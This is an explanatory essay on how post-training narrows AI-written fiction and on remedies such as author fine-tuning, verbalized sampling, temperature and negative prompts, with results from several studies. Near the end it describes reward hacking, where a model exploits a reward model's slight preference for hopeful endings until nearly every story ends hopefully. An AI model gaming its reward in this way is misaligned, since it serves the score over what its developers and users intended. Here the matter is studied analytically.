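In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked professional writers whether the writing was good, which none of these studies did, but they tested imitation instead of variety. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from Master of Fine Arts programs, to write passages of 200 to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. The writers got 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the books of 30 living authors, leaving out the passage to be imitated.

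The writers then judged pairs of passages without knowing which were by AI, and never judged their own. So did 131 college-educated general readers.

| Preferred the AI passage | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, writing quality | 17.3% | 62.2% |
| General readers, writing quality | 56.0% | 68.9% |
| Experts, closeness to the author's style | 28.0% | 81.1% |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 47.3% | 80.0% |

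Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that the experts' preference reversed because fine-tuning removed the clichés and ornate phrasing that had made the AI passages recognisable. The two columns aren't perfectly comparable, since the first covers three models and 50 authors and the second covers one model and 30 authors, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 45-point difference.

GPT-4o had already been through post-training before this fine-tuning, so post-training had not permanently limited it to a chatbot's voice. It is less clear whether the model gained range, because each fine-tuned version learned to write like one author. The 30 versions can differ from one another even if each is narrow. The prompts also supplied the events, so the models never had to invent a plot, a task in which many models fall back on familiar elements such as lighthouses.

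One of the 21 writers interviewed worried about having judged mainly on readability and chosen the easier passage over the more unusual one. This raises another doubt about the verdicts, since even experts may to some extent prefer familiar writing.

### Asking for several answers at once

Prompting is the easiest remedy to apply and works on models whose weights are secret. In verbalized sampling, the user asks the model for several answers and the probability of each. With the standard prompt, the user asks for five answers sampled at random, either from all possible answers or only from those with a probability below 0.10.

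Zhang, Yu and colleagues, who blame narrow output on raters' taste for familiar text, argue that the most typical response depends on how a request is worded. In their example, a model answered "Tell me a joke about coffee" five times with the same joke, about coffee getting mugged. Verbalized sampling asks for a range of jokes, so by their account the most typical response is itself a range, and the model produced five different jokes. When asked directly for a story about a bear, a model began three times with an old bear ambling through a forest or the morning mist. With verbalized sampling, one story was about Bernard, a bear who works as a tax accountant in Seattle.

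The method increased diversity in poems, stories and jokes by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and raised human ratings by 25.7 percent. It recovered 66.8 percent of the base model's diversity, and more capable models gained more. The researchers also report that it didn't reduce safety or factual accuracy. If a prompt can restore two-thirds of the variety while the model still handles harmful requests safely, most of the loss wasn't necessary for safety. However, a model could pass such a safety test and still be unable to write villains who aren't gentle.

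Asking the model for probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers at once and found it similar or slightly worse. When GPT-4o could give up to 1,000 answers to simple questions, the plain request scored 94.1 percent for coverage and verbalized sampling 92.2 percent. For Llama 8B, verbalized sampling scored higher, with 97.8 percent against 96.5 percent. These questions aren't fiction, but the result suggests that much of the benefit comes from letting the model see its earlier answers and avoid repeating them. Asking for a long list also lowers quality somewhat, which is why Zhang, Yu and colleagues usually ask for only a few answers at a time.

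### Temperature and negative prompts

Raising the temperature could in theory undo the sharpening caused by a preference for the familiar, but the setting applies to each token, not to whole plots. If training has cubed the probabilities of equally good plots, a temperature of 3 applied to whole plots would take the cube root and restore the original probabilities. Applied to each token, it also makes wrong words more likely. Suppose that at some point in a sentence the right word has a probability of 0.99 and a wrong one has 0.01. At a temperature of 3, the wrong word would appear 18 percent of the time, and a story contains hundreds of such points.

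Raising the temperature has been a poor remedy in experiments. Yun and colleagues found that the narrowing caused by chat templates persisted at high temperatures. When Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama to invent random people, it named more than 10 percent of them Astrid. Raising the temperature didn't solve the problem, because it sharply reduced quality.

Negative prompts, which tell a model what to avoid, do better. Deshpande and colleagues noticed that stories for different prompts tended to repeat the same patterns near the beginning. They had the model redraft each story under extra constraints meant to prevent this, and the second drafts were more varied on average. Not every redraft improved, so they kept only pairs in which the second version scored higher for both diversity and quality. Writers also have to know which habits to ban, and banning one won't help much if the model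 switches to a similar one, such as from the name Elias to Elara.

### Do emotional arcs and openings recover?

The main objection to these successes is that they may rely on the wrong measures. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, found that the variety of emotional arcs and openings still collapsed after training designed to preserve diversity. An emotional arc is how the feeling changes through a story, such as from despair to hope. An opening might be a line of dialogue, a description of the weather or a character waking up.

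An example in *CreativeInstruct* shows how the usual scores can miss such a collapse. Asked for a story about the only person who remembers yesterday, the tuned Llama began three stories with "I woke up to an eerie silence". One narrator then recalls a sunburn and an argument, another is trapped in a repeating day, and the third remembers a deadly storm. These differences would raise a diversity score based on topic, but a count of distinct openings would still be one.

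The workshop paper's preliminary diagnosis is reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit whatever raises its score. If a reward model has a slight, unintended preference for hopeful endings, training can amplify it until nearly every story ends hopefully.

DivPO would be vulnerable to this because it applies the quality threshold first. If the reward model puts all the bleak stories below the threshold, the most unusual story left will still be a hopeful one. Chung and colleagues' method has a similar weakness, since upvotes decide which story wins and deviation only changes how much the winning story counts. TOFU has no reward model, but it can only preserve arcs that are present in its examples or in the base model. Ling and colleagues found that Llama's wording became more varied after it unlearned sycophancy, which would also fit a hidden preference of this kind.

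Earlier claims of success therefore need to be narrower. DivPO produced more varied words, Chung and colleagues' method more varied meaning and style, and TOFU more varied phrasing and more distinct answers. *CreativeInstruct* went further by comparing the events in each plot and how they connect, but stories with different events can still follow the same emotional arc. None of these results shows that a model regained its emotional range. The objection doesn't apply to verbalized sampling or training on an author's books, which aren't forms of diversity-preserving post-training, but nobody seems to have checked whether those methods restore varied emotional arcs either.

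Alignment training has narrowed the range of emotional arcs and openings in AI stories, but that doesn't prove it must. DivPO accepts any measure of diversity, so researchers could give it one based on emotional arcs. They would also need a reward model that scores a good bleak story as highly as a good hopeful one, because otherwise the bleak story would never reach the pool from which DivPO picks its preferred responses.
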